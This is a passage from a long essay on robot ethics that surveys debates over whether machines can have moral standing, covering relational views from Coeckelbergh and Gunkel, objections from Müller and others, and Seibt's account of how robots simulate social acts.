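Some critics want to drop the question. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) want to discuss human welfare instead. They call debates in robot ethics "First World philosophical musings" at best, too far removed from what happens to people. They object even to describing robots as slaves, because they think one has to humanise a machine before one can enslave it.

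In 2024 Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk developed the argument in a paper with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. They held that machines aren't the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights, so a person who refuses to give a toaster the vote hasn't denied it anything. They also argued that talk of robot rights draws attention away from people whom machines are harming now, and that it could help companies avoid responsibility.

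Someone could think that a robot might one day be a moral patient and still regard the subject as a waste of time while software is wrongly rejecting people's job applications. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* makes roughly this complaint about distraction. It accepts that if people built a sentient robot in the distant future, they would have no reason to refuse it rights.

People who say that machines are the wrong kind of thing to have moral standing are also doing ontology, since they decide what a robot is before they decide what anyone owes it. Their view seems right to most people about today's robots, but extending it to every possible machine would require an argument that no artificial being could have whatever gives us our own moral standing. Birhane and her colleagues look for that argument in the idea that minds belong to living bodies in a shared human world, not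 to software running in a metal shell. This is a serious objection to treating a robot as a human mind in a different casing, but it is less clear why it should apply to a machine built to have a body it needed to look after.

The complaint about distraction is partly factual, and in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) tried to check it by comparing the literature on robot rights and moral status with the literature on reducing bias in algorithms. They say that AI ethics has a blind spot when concern for hypothetical machines draws attention away from documented harm to people. One of their examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool had learned from past hiring to mark down applications from women.

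| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per publication | 0.143 | 0.434 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Scholars publish about as much on the moral status of machines as on bias, although funders and governments show far more interest in bias. Karthikeyan and Boudourides think this mismatch is the blind spot. But in their figures, work on bias gets about three times as many grants for each publication and over seven times as many policy documents. We would expect the opposite if robot rights were taking money and political attention away from people. The gap in funding narrowed in the final year, which they attribute to a fall in grants for work on bias from an earlier peak.

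The number of publications on robots also looks too high, since it is more than thirty times the number Harris worked from. The subject has grown since his search, but a collection this large probably includes many that aren't about whether anyone can wrong a robot. If so, scholars may be paying much less attention to the subject than the table suggests.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides say that their results don't show one kind of research displacing the other, and that questions about the moral status of machines are legitimate. But they argue that people who urge caution about machines that might suffer should be at least as cautious about harms that researchers have already measured. This seems right when a funder or a government has to choose which to prioritize. It is a weaker reason for a philosopher to stop working on robot minds, since she might not audit recruitment software instead.

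Schwitzgebel's dilemma gives people who care mainly about human welfare a reason to want both inquiries. One of the two mistakes it describes is sacrificing human interests for machines that have no interests, which is more likely if nobody has worked out how to judge a robot's claims. Schwitzgebel and Garza's rule that a machine should not prompt reactions that don't match its real moral status would also protect people now, whatever robots turn out to be. Companies that followed it could not sell a lonely widower a robot that begs him not to cancel his subscription.

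## The view that appearance and relations come first

In *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good*, Coeckelbergh (2009) argued that ethicists who hold the properties view, and so start with what goes on inside a robot, miss much of what matters about "personal" robots, such as the robot pets, toys and sex robots that people might soon find as ordinary as television. He called the article a methodological reflection on roboethics, and he said little in it about which robots are good or bad.

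### Two habits in roboethics

Coeckelbergh thinks that ethicists focus too much on what is in a robot's mind. His example is Levy, who needed a test for consciousness before he could say how people should treat robots. Coeckelbergh objects that this approach relies on proof of inner states, which is very hard to get, while ethicists pay little attention to how people experience the robots they already have. A girl who sleeps beside a robot dog for a year, for example, may grow up a little differently because of it, whether or not the dog is conscious.

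Coeckelbergh does find one of Levy's arguments that doesn't depend on consciousness interesting. Levy argues that children who see their parents hit a robot may learn to treat people the same way. Coeckelbergh points out that the same could be true of many other artefacts, but he thinks the argument shows how easily people's moral imagination crosses the line between human beings and other things.

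Coeckelbergh also objects to treating roboethics as applied ethics, and gives Veruggio's Roadmap as a typical case. Someone who believes that paying for sex is wrong, for example, can condemn sex robots without knowing anything about what happens between people and these machines. Engineers do something similar when they try to program a machine with rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, although Asimov's own stories show such rules going wrong in particular situations. Coeckelbergh adds that ethicists who only ask whether an act is right or wrong worry only about what might go wrong. He wants them to ask, "what if all goes right, is it still good to live with these robots?"

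The usual rules don't settle that question. A care home could follow every recommendation on safety, liability, privacy and consent while its residents spent their last years talking mainly to machines. The charge that applied ethicists ignore what happens in practice is less fair. Van Wynsberghe later built her approach on the details of how nurses care for people, and the German Ethics Council considered what a robot might do to a resident's identity and relationships. Coeckelbergh's criticism fits people who do applied ethics badly, by applying a principle without looking at the case.

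### Appearance and human good

Coeckelbergh's alternative starts from how a robot appears, such as whether its face looks human, and what it is like to deal with a machine that looks that way. He assumed that the robots of 2009 felt nothing. But people talk to some of them as if they had feelings, and he thought this matters to ethics because it affects how people live. He called his approach "self-consciously anthropocentric instead of robocentric", meaning that ethicists should worry much more about what people think, feel and dream of than about the robot. At this stage he dismissed talk of moral robots with rights as fantasy.

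Coeckelbergh denies that his ethics of appearance is behaviourist, though the two may sound alike because both look at the outside of the machine. He is interested in what the robot does to people, not in its behaviour as such. Danaher treats a robot dog's yelp as evidence about the robot, whereas Coeckelbergh is concerned with its effect on the owner, who may wince, feel guilty or burst out laughing. To find out what the yelp means to her, a researcher has to understand her, not just record the dog. Coeckelbergh doesn't reject behaviourism either. He takes no side on whether mental states are patterns of behaviour, because he thinks theories of robot minds have little bearing on the ethics of living with robots.

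He wasn't entirely neutral, however, since he said outright that existing robots are not sentient. He could hardly have advised ethicists to worry about humans instead if he had thought that robot dogs might be in pain. So even the human-centred approach relied on a view of what robots are, though nearly everyone shared that view.

Coeckelbergh uses "human good" to mean what makes a human life go well. Like Aristotle, he asks how people should live and what habits and character they should develop, not only what they should do in a given situation. He believes that some goods are good for everybody, but that there are many good ways to live. He takes a list of such goods from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose "capabilities" include health, imagination, affiliation and play. But an ethicist who starts with a finished list is again judging from outside, so Coeckelbergh wants to start from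 people's experience with particular robots and only then discuss what a good such as play consists of.

Suppose a retired man spends an hour every evening teaching tricks to a robot dog. Coeckelbergh would first watch the man and listen to him, and might conclude that he has found a new way of playing. Someone who thinks play requires a partner who can enjoy it would say this isn't play. Others may experience the same robot differently, as Coeckelbergh says residents of nursing homes already do. He expects people who grow up with robots to see them differently from people who meet them in old age. He also wants ethicists to use their imagination, because many possible ways of living with robots don't exist yet.

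This method doesn't seem to offer a way to tell whether a new practice is good. If the retired man gave up his friends for the robot dog, he could claim to have redefined affiliation. Coeckelbergh could answer that friendship is good for everyone, but he would then be using a standard that doesn't come from the man's life with the robot. Coeckelbergh said that his approach could usefully complement existing ones, and that is probably the best way to take it. Listening to the man gives a better understanding of what is at stake for him, but judging whether the robot is bad for him still requires some idea of a good life.

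### From human good to moral standing

In 2010 Coeckelbergh returned to the question of what people owe to robots. He argued that moral consideration is "extrinsic", meaning that people give it to a being within their social relations and that it doesn't belong to the being by itself. A robot's features still count, but only as people experience them.

Coeckelbergh compared robots with pigs. In the meat industry a pig is a unit of production, but a pig that lives with a family may be almost a member of it. He wanted ethicists to study and evaluate these relations before asking what kind of animal a pig is. Likewise, he thought it made no sense to talk about the rights of robots in general. A robot that takes part in a family's life might have some claim on the family, even if an equally intelligent robot in a car factory had none. Such claims would be weaker than rights, and nobody could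 work them out without first examining the relation.

The comparison between a pet pig and a pig in a factory farm explains why people treat two similar animals so differently. But many people who know about both pigs think that the factory pig can suffer as much as the pet and that its suffering should count as much. They conclude that the difference in how people relate to the two pigs should be corrected. Coeckelbergh wanted people to criticise such relations, but it isn't clear on what grounds they could do so without appealing to what pigs can feel.

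*The Moral Standing of Machines*, which Coeckelbergh published three years later, relies more on doubts about other minds. He responds to these doubts by starting from the relation that a person who lives with a robot already has with it, rather than treating the two as strangers with a gap between them. The person knows the robot in the unspoken way people know how to ride a bicycle. He thinks philosophers who want to discuss the standing of machines should talk to people with this kind of knowledge.

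Coeckelbergh also wants to make sense of why people treat robots differently from how their beliefs would suggest. Owners of robot pets generally know that these are machines, yet they stroke them and take care not to drop them. He says that anyone who holds the properties view has to call this childish or ignorant. He also thinks that anyone who calls a robot a "machine" or "it" has already taken a moral stance. He wants to keep several ways of seeing a robot open, without concluding that people who cuddle robots are right. He thinks that some of these ways are better than others, but that no general theory can rank them in advance.

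Coeckelbergh noticed that "standing depends on relations" could become just another doctrine about what exists. To avoid this, he shifted attention from relations between things to the relation between the person who ascribes standing and the being that receives it. That relation depends partly on language, culture and technology, and partly on the particular encounter. The philosopher Jacques Derrida wrote about how his cat looked at him in the bathroom, and insisted that he meant a real cat, not cats in general. Donna Haraway, who writes about people and animals, complained that Derrida still ignored how he and the cat presumably greeted each other every morning. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers make the same mistake with robots, and that they need stories about a particular robot dog at least as much as arguments about moral standing.

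If an old woman treats her robot seal as a baby, he would discuss her relation to the seal and might never address the seal's moral standing. He doubts that a robot will ever make the kind of demand on us that another person makes. He also mentions the argument that a machine can't be a true companion because it isn't vulnerable in the way we are.

Torrance, commenting on this approach in Birmingham in 2012, pointed out that doubts about other minds come from Descartes, and so from the tradition that Coeckelbergh wants to leave. Coeckelbergh agrees. He says that he was using his opponents' own assumptions against them, and that people don't need absolute certainty. This is sensible, but it also helps his opponents. If someone can know a robot well enough by living with it, a vet can know well enough that a dog is in pain, and the argument from doubt no longer gives us a reason to abandon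 the properties view. Living with something also doesn't guarantee that we know it. A resident can have a close relation with her robot seal and still wrongly believe that it is starving.

### Whether robots can and should have rights

Gunkel reached a similar position in 2018 by a different argument. He thought people were confusing the question of whether robots *can* have rights, which depends on what they are, with the question of whether they *should*, which depends on what people ought to do. David Hume had pointed out that an "ought" does not follow from an "is" without further argument. Answering yes or no to each question gives four possible positions, and Gunkel objected to all of them.

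- Robots cannot have rights, so they should not. Birhane and her colleagues, who wrote later, take roughly this position. Gunkel objected that it treats every robot as a tool, which is too crude a description of a machine that people talk to and may become attached to.
- Robots can have rights, so they should. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this is true of some possible machines. Gunkel objected that someone has to choose the property that qualifies a robot, define it and detect it, and that people keep failing at all three.
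- Robots can have rights, but they should not. This is Bryson's position. Gunkel objected that she expects people to suppress their ordinary social responses, and that keeping slaves might be bad for the owners even if the slaves were machines.
- Robots cannot have rights, but they should. Kate Darling, an American researcher on robots and law, wants legal protection for social robots, partly because people who are cruel to robots may become crueller to each other. Gunkel objected that this protects robots only for the sake of human beings.

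The second objection isn't quite fair to Schwitzgebel and Garza, whose argument doesn't require anyone to choose the property, though they still face the problem of detecting it. The fourth objection will trouble only people who already suspect that robots matter for their own sake. Someone who thinks robots don't can agree that the law would be protecting people.

Gunkel develops his case against basing moral standing on properties in a chapter of *Social Robotics and the Good Life* (Loh and Loh, 2023). He says that philosophers have repeatedly chosen properties that later looked arbitrary or prejudiced. When Odysseus came home from Troy, he hanged a dozen slave girls he suspected of misbehaving. He owned the girls, and in his society only the male head of a household had full standing. Later philosophers preferred reason, which excluded animals, and then the capacity to suffer. These properties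 are also hard to define. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined trying to build a computer that feels pain, and concluded that nobody could because our concept of pain is too confused to program.

The slave girls are a strange example for a relational view, however. Most of us think Odysseus was wrong about them, which means they had moral standing even while everyone around them treated them as property. If standing came from how people related to them, they had very little, and later generations only began to relate to people differently rather than correcting a mistake. Gunkel could reply that the girls made a claim on Odysseus and he refused to recognize it. But then their standing didn't depend on his attitude, and a natural explanation for it is that they were afraid and wanted to live.

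### Ethics before ontology

The idea that someone can make a claim on us before we know what she is comes from the twentieth-century French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Philosophers had usually decided what a being was before working out what they owed it. Levinas reversed this order, holding that ethics comes before ontology. When another person faces us, he argued, we have to respond to her, even if we do so by walking away, and only afterwards do we classify her or wonder about her mind. By her "face" he means this event of facing us, not her eyes and mouth.

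Levinas had only human beings in mind, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh ask whether an animal or a robot might face us in this way. Coeckelbergh leaves the answer to people's encounters with particular robots. Gunkel also thinks that in practice we first treat some beings as mattering and others as not, and later "find" the properties that seem to justify it. In support, he cites experiments in which people treated computers as social beings or felt sympathy for robots regardless of what they knew about how the machines worked.

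Suppose that a woman on a railway platform sees a man collapse. She runs over and starts pressing on his chest without asking herself whether he is conscious or a subject of a life. Then she notices that the "man" is a dummy from a first-aid course, and she stops. Her first response seems to support Levinas, because it came before she knew what she was responding to. But whether she owed it anything depended on what it was. Gunkel could reply that she has merely begun to relate to the dummy in a new way, which is true, but she does so because a dummy can't die. Gunkel's evidence is only about the order in which people react, which can differ from the order in which they justify their reactions.

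Levinas's reversal is more persuasive as advice for cases where we can't find out in time. If the woman can't tell whether she sees a man or a dummy, she should help first. The same rule would protect a robot that might be in pain, until someone found out whether it was.

### Persons and things

In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), Gunkel examined the two categories, person and thing, into which Western morality and law sort almost everything. Kant held that things have value only as means, whereas persons are ends in themselves. People who argue about robots usually want to treat them as persons or keep treating them as things. Gunkel thinks robots fit neither category, because they are manufactured objects but also have a social presence that tools such as hammers lack. He concludes that the categories are at fault and that people should rebuild them instead of forcing robots into one or the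 other.

In his chapter for Loh and Loh, Gunkel gives examples of people who don't divide the world into persons and things. The Plains Cree language sorts everything into animate and inanimate. A record player is animate but a record, a radio or a television set is not, and some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson reports that the Japanese word *inochi*, "life", can also mean the most essential quality of a manufactured thing, so people can experience a robot as living. Gunkel uses these examples only to show that the division into persons and things isn't inevitable. He doesn't claim that these ways of thinking are better, and he warns that Western philosophers have a bad habit of using other cultures to repair their own.

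Grammar is weak evidence for this, since German speakers don't think a spoon is male just because its noun is masculine. The Cree example becomes more relevant when Gunkel quotes the artist Archer Pechawis, who adds that all things, animate or inanimate, have a place in the circle of kinship. Western categories are also less rigid than Gunkel suggests, since the law already protects animals that people own. A similar law could protect some robots without reworking the distinction between persons and things.

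The book's subtitle includes the phrase "a moral and legal ontology", which is surprising from someone who puts ethics first. Coeckelbergh had already accepted in 2010 that his approach needed a "social ontology", an account of how people and other beings depend on one another. Both need a view of what exists, but they reject the demand that people settle the nature of a single robot, taken by itself, before asking how to treat it.

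### Müller's objections

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who writes about AI and robotics, raised two objections to relational views in 2021. The first is that they would give moral standing to anything people cherish. A widow may cherish her husband's old car and talk to it every day. If relations are enough, the car seems to have moral standing. The second is that relational philosophers mistake our uncertainty about a fact for the absence of one. Nobody knows how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but there was a number. Likewise, a robot either feels pain or doesn't, even if no one can ever find out which.

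Defenders can answer the first objection by saying that cherishing something isn't yet a social relation. Coeckelbergh had in mind robots that take part in social life, which a car doesn't. But a companion robot presumably differs from the car because it can recognise a person, answer her and remember what she said, and these abilities are properties of the robot. Henrik Skaug Sætra, another critic, concluded that the relational view is really a properties view. In the Brisbane trial of the robot seal, residents looked at the seal much more when its robotics were on. This gives Sætra some support, since what the seal could do plainly affected how they related to it.

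Gunkel accepts that properties play a part, but says they matter only as they appear to us within a relation. This fits the seal well. It is less convincing where appearance and fact differ, as they may with Smids's robot dog. If its owner learns that the scream is only a recording, she has good reason to change her mind about what she owes the dog, because she has learned a fact about it and not just seen it from another angle. Sætra also complained that the relational view is still centred on human beings, since people are the ones who grant or refuse standing. Gunkel agrees, and replies that morality is a human activity, just as physics is a human science. But the comparison doesn't support making moral standing depend on relations, since physicists don't think a planet's mass depends on their relation to it.

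If affection can give something moral standing, people might lose theirs when others are indifferent to them. Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who criticises companion robots, fears that people could use the relational view to treat other human beings as things. Gunkel responds by quoting the theologian Anne Foerst, who says that each of us assigns personhood to very few people. We try to care about a million people dying in an earthquake in China, she says, but our own dog's illness may matter more to us. This is probably true of our feelings, but it doesn't answer Richardson. Someone can be more upset about her dog and still know that the earthquake is far worse. She can only know this if what she owes people doesn't depend on how close she feels to them.

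Critics have often called the view relativist, because different people relate to the same robot in different ways. Gunkel prefers to call it pluralist, borrowing the idea that people have to establish their standards together and keep renewing them, which is different from accepting any standard at all. This describes how a care home might agree on rules for its robots, but it leaves open what happens to beings who can't join the discussion. Odysseus's slave girls, for example, had no say in the standards that his neighbours may well have agreed on together.

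Gunkel has a better reply to Müller's second objection. In a note to his chapter, he says he doesn't deny that there is a thing as it is in itself. It is "not nothing", but we can't know it. So he doesn't confuse uncertainty with an absence of fact, and Müller's objection, taken literally, doesn't apply to him. But the reply creates a problem for his view. If there is a fact about whether a robot suffers, people might all relate to the robot in a friendly, well-considered way and still be torturing it. And a robot that could suffer but had spent its whole existence in a locked warehouse would have no relations with anyone. It would be very odd if that meant nobody could wrong it.

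Being uncertain whether a robot has a mind also doesn't mean we know nothing about the question. Gunkel argues that someone can always attribute a robot's convincing behavior to clever programmers, and can always answer a critic who denies that it has a mind by saying that future robots may be different. Both points are true, but they are reasons to be careful and keep investigating.

### Indirect standing

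Another view is that the widow's car has indirect moral standing, meaning that people have duties concerning it that they owe to someone else. A neighbour who scratches the car wrongs the widow, and more seriously than if he had scratched a car she disliked. On this view, her attachment to the car matters morally even though the car cannot be hurt. Kant similarly treated cruelty to animals as bad for the character of the person who is cruel, and Darling extends his argument to robots. Levy's worry about children who watch their parents hit a robot also fits this view.

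Indirect standing can justify many duties regarding robots. A care home should not throw away a robot seal that a resident loves, even if replacing it would cost less than repairing it. Staff shouldn't mock her for talking to it, and perhaps they should handle it gently in front of her, since seeing a nurse pick it up by the tail would distress her. People can accept these duties whatever they believe about robot minds. The relational view helps explain why the duties apply to her seal but not to an identical one in the storeroom.

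But indirect standing is not what we usually mean by moral standing, because nobody owes the seal anything for its own sake. Suppose the resident dies and leaves no family or friends who care about the seal. If its standing was indirect, the home can now throw it away without wronging anybody, whereas it would still have duties to a living dog. A relational philosopher who answers Müller this way has a sensible account of how to treat robots that people love, but has given up the claim that relations alone can make it possible to wrong a robot. Anyone who keeps that claim still has to explain why relations don't give the car moral standing too.

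### A graded version from 2026

In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) tried to turn the relational view into something regulators could use. They write mainly about chatbots, which have no robot body, but they share Gunkel's principle that moral consideration comes from relations and doesn't require anyone to verify an inner life. They sort interactions into four levels and attach duties to each.

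| Level | Example | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A calculator or search engine | Meet ordinary standards of product safety |
| Instrumental relation | A system that learns someone's preferences and makes recommendations | Tell users that it adapts to them, and let them control this |
| Affective relation | A chatbot that remembers past conversations and matches the user's mood | Disclose these features and watch for signs of dependence |
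| Deep bond | A companion that the company sells as a friend or partner | Help users through any change of personality, and give extra protection to vulnerable people |

They test their assessment on Replika as it was before its makers removed erotic conversation without warning in 2023. They put it at the highest level because it had a lasting memory and a stable personality, mirrored its users' emotions and rewarded them for coming back. They cite research that found the share of posts about mental health on a Replika forum rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent after the change. Such posts were still rare, but the fivefold rise suggests that the change hurt some people. Such an assessment before the launch might well have led the company to give its users notice.

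Pasandi and Pasandi anticipate Müller's first objection, which they call the risk of "moral inflation". They don't want duties to arise whenever someone names a robot vacuum cleaner. Only sustained, adaptive and reciprocal engagement that affects people's emotions or sense of who they are counts towards the higher levels. This excludes the widow's car, though they admit that the boundary between the second and third levels isn't sharp. But the car is excluded because it has no memory and can't adapt, so the classification again depends largely on features of the machine. Engineers can at least check these features, which makes them far more practical than consciousness as a basis for regulation.

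Pasandi and Pasandi partly meet the second objection too. They say explicitly that they aren't claiming that present systems are conscious or that analysing relations can get around the problem of consciousness, so they leave open whether these systems are conscious. But they also call the barrier to verifying consciousness in machines "total", which is hard to reconcile with research they describe. In 2023, a team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers took indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories and found that no existing system met them. Pasandi and Pasandi object that nobody knows which theory is right. That makes the result uncertain, but it is still some evidence.

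For the highest level they recommend "precautionary" moral consideration. They argue that wrongly denying standing to a conscious machine could prolong its suffering, whereas wrongly granting standing leads only to some unnecessary caution. This argument relies on the possibility that the machine is conscious, which was supposed not to matter. It also underestimates the harm of wrongly granting standing, which in Schwitzgebel's firefighter example leads to a man's death.

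The duties they actually list are much less demanding, because almost all of them protect users. A company has to warn people before it changes a companion's personality, support them through the change, and take special care with children and lonely people. The rules would not protect a robot companion that nobody used any more, so its makers could delete it without telling anyone.

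## The view that interactions must be described before they are judged

Coeckelbergh told ethicists to look at what happens between people and robots, but he didn't give them a systematic way to describe it. Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, has been working on one since the early 2010s. Seibt thinks that when a carer reports that a robot "greeted" a resident, we don't yet know what took place between them, so we can't tell whether it was good for the resident.

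Hakli and Seibt (2017), in *Sociality and Normativity for Robots*, say that "robo-ethics is not enough". Applied ethicists usually bring a case under a familiar category and then use the principles that belong to it. They treat a hoist as a tool and ask whether it is safe, and they treat a nurse as a person with duties and ask whether she respects her patients. Hakli and Seibt think that social robots can't be handled this way because they fit none of our categories. People respond to them as social partners, which they don't do with a ticket machine. Yet on the usual philosophical account, both partners in a social interaction need consciousness, reason, free will and a grasp of norms, and hardly anyone thinks that robots have these. So either people are mistaken when they treat robots as social partners, or the usual account is too narrow.

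Hakli and Seibt think the account is too narrow, and they want ontologists and philosophers of mind to help repair it. They are less definite about when this has to happen. They say in one place that good ethical assessments are possible only "in tandem" with better descriptions, and in another that philosophers must tackle the conceptual questions "in addition to or even before" the ethical ones. The first claim is weaker and much easier to defend. It would let a care home make a provisional decision and revise it as researchers learn more, whereas requiring description to come first would make the home wait, perhaps for decades.

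They also say that nothing people made before could itself draw a social response. This exaggerates a little, since children have always talked to dolls, but a machine that answers is harder to classify than a doll.

### Philosophy of, for and by social robotics

Seibt, in *Robophilosophy*, explains that she coined that name in 2013 to echo Veruggio's "roboethics" and to signal that the problems go beyond ethics. A conference series under the same name began in 2014. She divides the work into three parts:

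- Philosophy *of* social robotics asks what people's dealings with robots mean for older ideas. Many Western philosophers have treated self-consciousness, freedom and the ability to act on norms as a package that only human beings have, and democracies justify political authority partly by appeal to it. If people accept partners that have some of the package without the rest, philosophers have to rethink it.
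- Philosophy *for* social robotics supplies concepts that roboticists can use. For example, philosophers can work out what a machine would have to do before anyone could properly say that it cares for a patient or coaches a dieter.
- Philosophy *by* social robotics uses robots as experimental equipment. A philosopher could program rival moral theories into robots and see which one leads to decisions that fit our intuitions, or vary a robot's design to test theories of how people read each other's minds.

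An experiment with rival moral theories would show which theory agrees with our intuitions, but not whether those intuitions are right. Seibt's own work belongs mostly to the second part. Researchers on human–robot interaction come from robotics, psychology, anthropology and sociology, and she thinks they lack a common language for describing what a robot does.

### Describing a robot without giving it a mind

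Engineers say that a robot recognises a resident, greets her and smiles. Taken literally, these verbs imply that the robot has beliefs and intentions. But an engineer who reports only that a motor raised the corners of a plastic mouth leaves out what the resident responded to. Seibt's "soft problem" is how to describe people's social interactions with robots without assuming from the outset that robots have beliefs and intentions.

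In a lecture recorded in Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024), Seibt discusses some ways around the problem. Some people say that human beings are only neurons firing, so the same verbs fit people and robots equally well. But then it is unclear why we shouldn't also say that a doorbell greets visitors. Others say that people make up their concepts and can stretch "greet" to cover robots. That is true, but stretching the word may still be a bad idea.

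Seibt finds that roboticists often prefer a third answer, treating the interaction as a kind of theatre. Cynthia Breazeal, who built the expressive robot Kismet, wrote that people deal with such a machine "as if it were a person" and may eventually treat it as a friend. Seibt thinks this is the wrong kind of "as if".

### Pretence and simulation

In her own chapter of Hakli and Seibt's book, Seibt argues that nobody can make-believe that a robot is a person. A girl can pretend that a stick is her horse because the stick resembles a horse in some ways, such as being something she can sit astride. But calling someone a person is partly a matter of taking on commitments towards her, much as making a promise is. Someone who only pretends to promise has made no promise, not even a weak one. Likewise, Seibt thinks, someone who calls a robot a person either takes on the commitments or doesn't.

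When an actor playing Romeo promises Juliet that he will come back, the actor isn't bound by the promise, because it is Romeo's. A resident who introduces the care robot to visitors as her boyfriend may likewise be playing a part and committing herself to nothing. The argument allows that people sometimes pretend with robots, but it shows that pretending can't produce a partial social relation of the kind Breazeal's phrase seems to suggest.

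Seibt instead locates the "as if" in the robot. When a resident says good morning to a robot and it answers, she has really greeted it, and the robot has simulated a greeting in return. Seibt thinks this changes the premises of the ethical debate, including those behind the complaint that robots draw people into inauthentic relations, because critics who make that complaint often assume that the person is playing make-believe.

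### Five ways to greet a resident

Seibt treats simulation as a similarity between two processes. She distinguishes five kinds and defines them formally as relations between systems of processes. They range from simulations that match the original in every part that makes it work to those that match it only roughly and in some parts.

Suppose a nurse recognises a resident, smiles and says "Good morning". The table informally describes the five kinds, starting with the closest.

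| Kind of simulation | What it matches | How a robot might greet the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Functional replication | Everything that makes the act work, but in a different material | It picks her out as the woman it talked to yesterday, and some state inside it does the same job as the nurse's pleasure at seeing her |
| Imitation | Much of how the act works, as well as how it looks | It identifies her and speaks softly because she slept badly, but nothing inside it does the job of pleasure |
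| Mimicking | The act as others see and hear it | It turns, smiles and says "Good morning" with her name, which it reads from a list of rooms |
| Displaying | A few typical signs of the act | A smile appears on its screen whenever something moves in the doorway |
| Approximating | A rough likeness to part of the act | It beeps and tilts its screen |

A visitor in the corridor might not be able to tell the first three robots apart. But if the resident swaps rooms with her neighbour, the robot that mimics a greeting will call her by the neighbour's name, which could upset someone who is already unsure where she is. A care home that had asked only whether the robot "greets residents by name" would not have predicted this.

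The same robot can also simulate different parts of an act in different ways. In the lecture recorded by Bielefeld University, Seibt splits a greeting into steps and compares Kismet with the robot Sophia. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that Kismet is poor at recognising people and worse at smiling but has a good voice, and that Sophia would score differently on the same steps. Both robots greet people, and we can use the scheme to say where their greetings differ.

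### Degrees of sociality between unequal partners

On the traditional account, none of the robots in the table takes part in a social interaction, because they lack capacities that the resident has. Seibt drops the requirement that the partners be equal. For her, an interaction can be social even if one partner really performs her part and the other only simulates its own. She points out that we already need a similar allowance for animals, since people seem to interact socially with dogs, which can't state any norms.

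How social an interaction is then depends partly on how closely the robot simulates its part and partly on how demanding that part is. Seibt lists about ten levels of coordination, though she says the exact number doesn't matter much. Near the bottom, people spread out in a lift to keep a comfortable distance. Further up, they follow the local etiquette, see at a glance that someone wants to open a door, or work out what that person is thinking. At the top, they act as a team and think of what they do as "ours".

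Seibt thinks that a robot can really do some of the things near the bottom. If it slows down in a corridor to let a resident pass, it keeps its distance just as a person would, and we needn't call this a simulation. Higher up, robots mostly simulate. A robot that says "Good morning" only before noon acts in accordance with a norm, but it doesn't follow the norm as a nurse would, because it doesn't know that silence would be rude.

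A description also has to include how each partner understands the interaction. Seibt counts seven perspectives in a greeting between a resident and a nurse. The resident has a view of what she is doing, of how the nurse will take it, and of what anyone else would call it. The nurse has the same three. The seventh is that of society, whose norms determine what counts as a greeting. If a robot takes the nurse's place, it can only simulate the nurse's three perspectives, and the resident may misjudge them, for example by believing that the robot is pleased to see her when it has only detected movement in the doorway.

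If sociality comes in degrees, it is hard to say where it stops. A shop door that plays a recorded welcome approximates a greeting, so the scheme seems to give it a very low degree of sociality, though some people will think it has none. Other contributors to Hakli and Seibt's book draw a line. Mark Bickhard argues that to be social, rather than merely simulate being social, a being must have a stake in the world, as living things do because they have to keep themselves going. He thinks robots could one day have such a stake but don't yet. Johannes Brandl and Frank Esken reserve full social agency for beings that understand a norm as a norm. Such a being follows a rule because it applies, not just because a stronger member of the group enforces it or others expect it.

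These disagreements are less serious than they look, because Seibt wants her scheme to record what each side requires. If Bickhard says that the robots in the corridor have no stake in anything, Seibt can agree and still describe how the robots differ from one another. But someone deciding whether a robot's company relieves a resident's isolation will want to know which of these differences matter, and can't learn that from the scheme alone.

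### What engineers mean by an ontology

Engineers also write ontologies, but they mean something different by the word. A formal ontology is a shared vocabulary that lists the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, precisely enough for a computer to use. If one company's software counts the operator as part of the "agent" and another's doesn't, their records of the same accident will differ on who did what.

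The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published a standard of this kind, IEEE 7007, in 2021. It defines terms that designers need to deal with the ethics of robots, such as norms, privacy, transparency and accountability, and gives formal axioms for them. The journal *Applied Ontology* published an article on moral agency in 2026, so this kind of work now covers the concept that Floridi and Johnson argued about.

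Such a vocabulary makes people's assumptions consistent but doesn't show which ones are right. Suppose it includes the rule that every moral agent is accountable for what it does. If someone enters a lifting robot as a moral agent, the software will infer that the robot is accountable for the patient's broken hip, even if that classification is wrong. Philosophers and lawyers have to decide whether the robot should be classified that way.

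Seibt's ontology could still be useful to the people who write these vocabularies. A log that now records that a robot greeted someone might instead record that it displayed a greeting. An investigator reading it later would then be less likely to assume that the robot knew who was there.

### Integrative Social Robotics

Seibt turned this work into a design method because she thinks the usual order leads to bad decisions. Engineers build a robot, a company puts it on the market, and an ethics committee that knows little about the technology then approves or rejects it. In 2010 the Danish Council of Ethics called people's interactions with care robots "too undignified for a human to enter into". In Hakli and Seibt's book, Seibt objects that ethical advice shouldn't rest on impressions of what a robot is. She cites evidence that people with autism or dementia sometimes benefit more from a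 robot than from a person.

The trials of robot seals and of robots for autistic children are less encouraging. Benefit also only partly answers the charge of indignity, since a treatment can calm someone and still demean her. But Seibt is right that the Council needed to say which interactions it had in mind. Being lifted by a machine, being reminded by one to take a pill and being told by one that it loves you are very different, and all three are unlikely to be undignified for the same reason.

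Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, in *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, describe the difficulty as a "triple gridlock". Without a good description of what happens between people and robots, researchers can't evaluate the effects, and without an evaluation, governments can't regulate responsibly. Existing rules also prevent the long-term studies that would produce the description. The gridlock extends David Collingridge's 1980 dilemma, in which people can often judge a technology's effects only when it is too late to remove it.

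Integrative Social Robotics, or ISR, is meant to break the gridlock. It has five principles:

- **Process:** The team designs interactions and treats the robot as a means to them.
- **Quality:** Experts from all relevant disciplines, including the humanities, work on the project from beginning to end.
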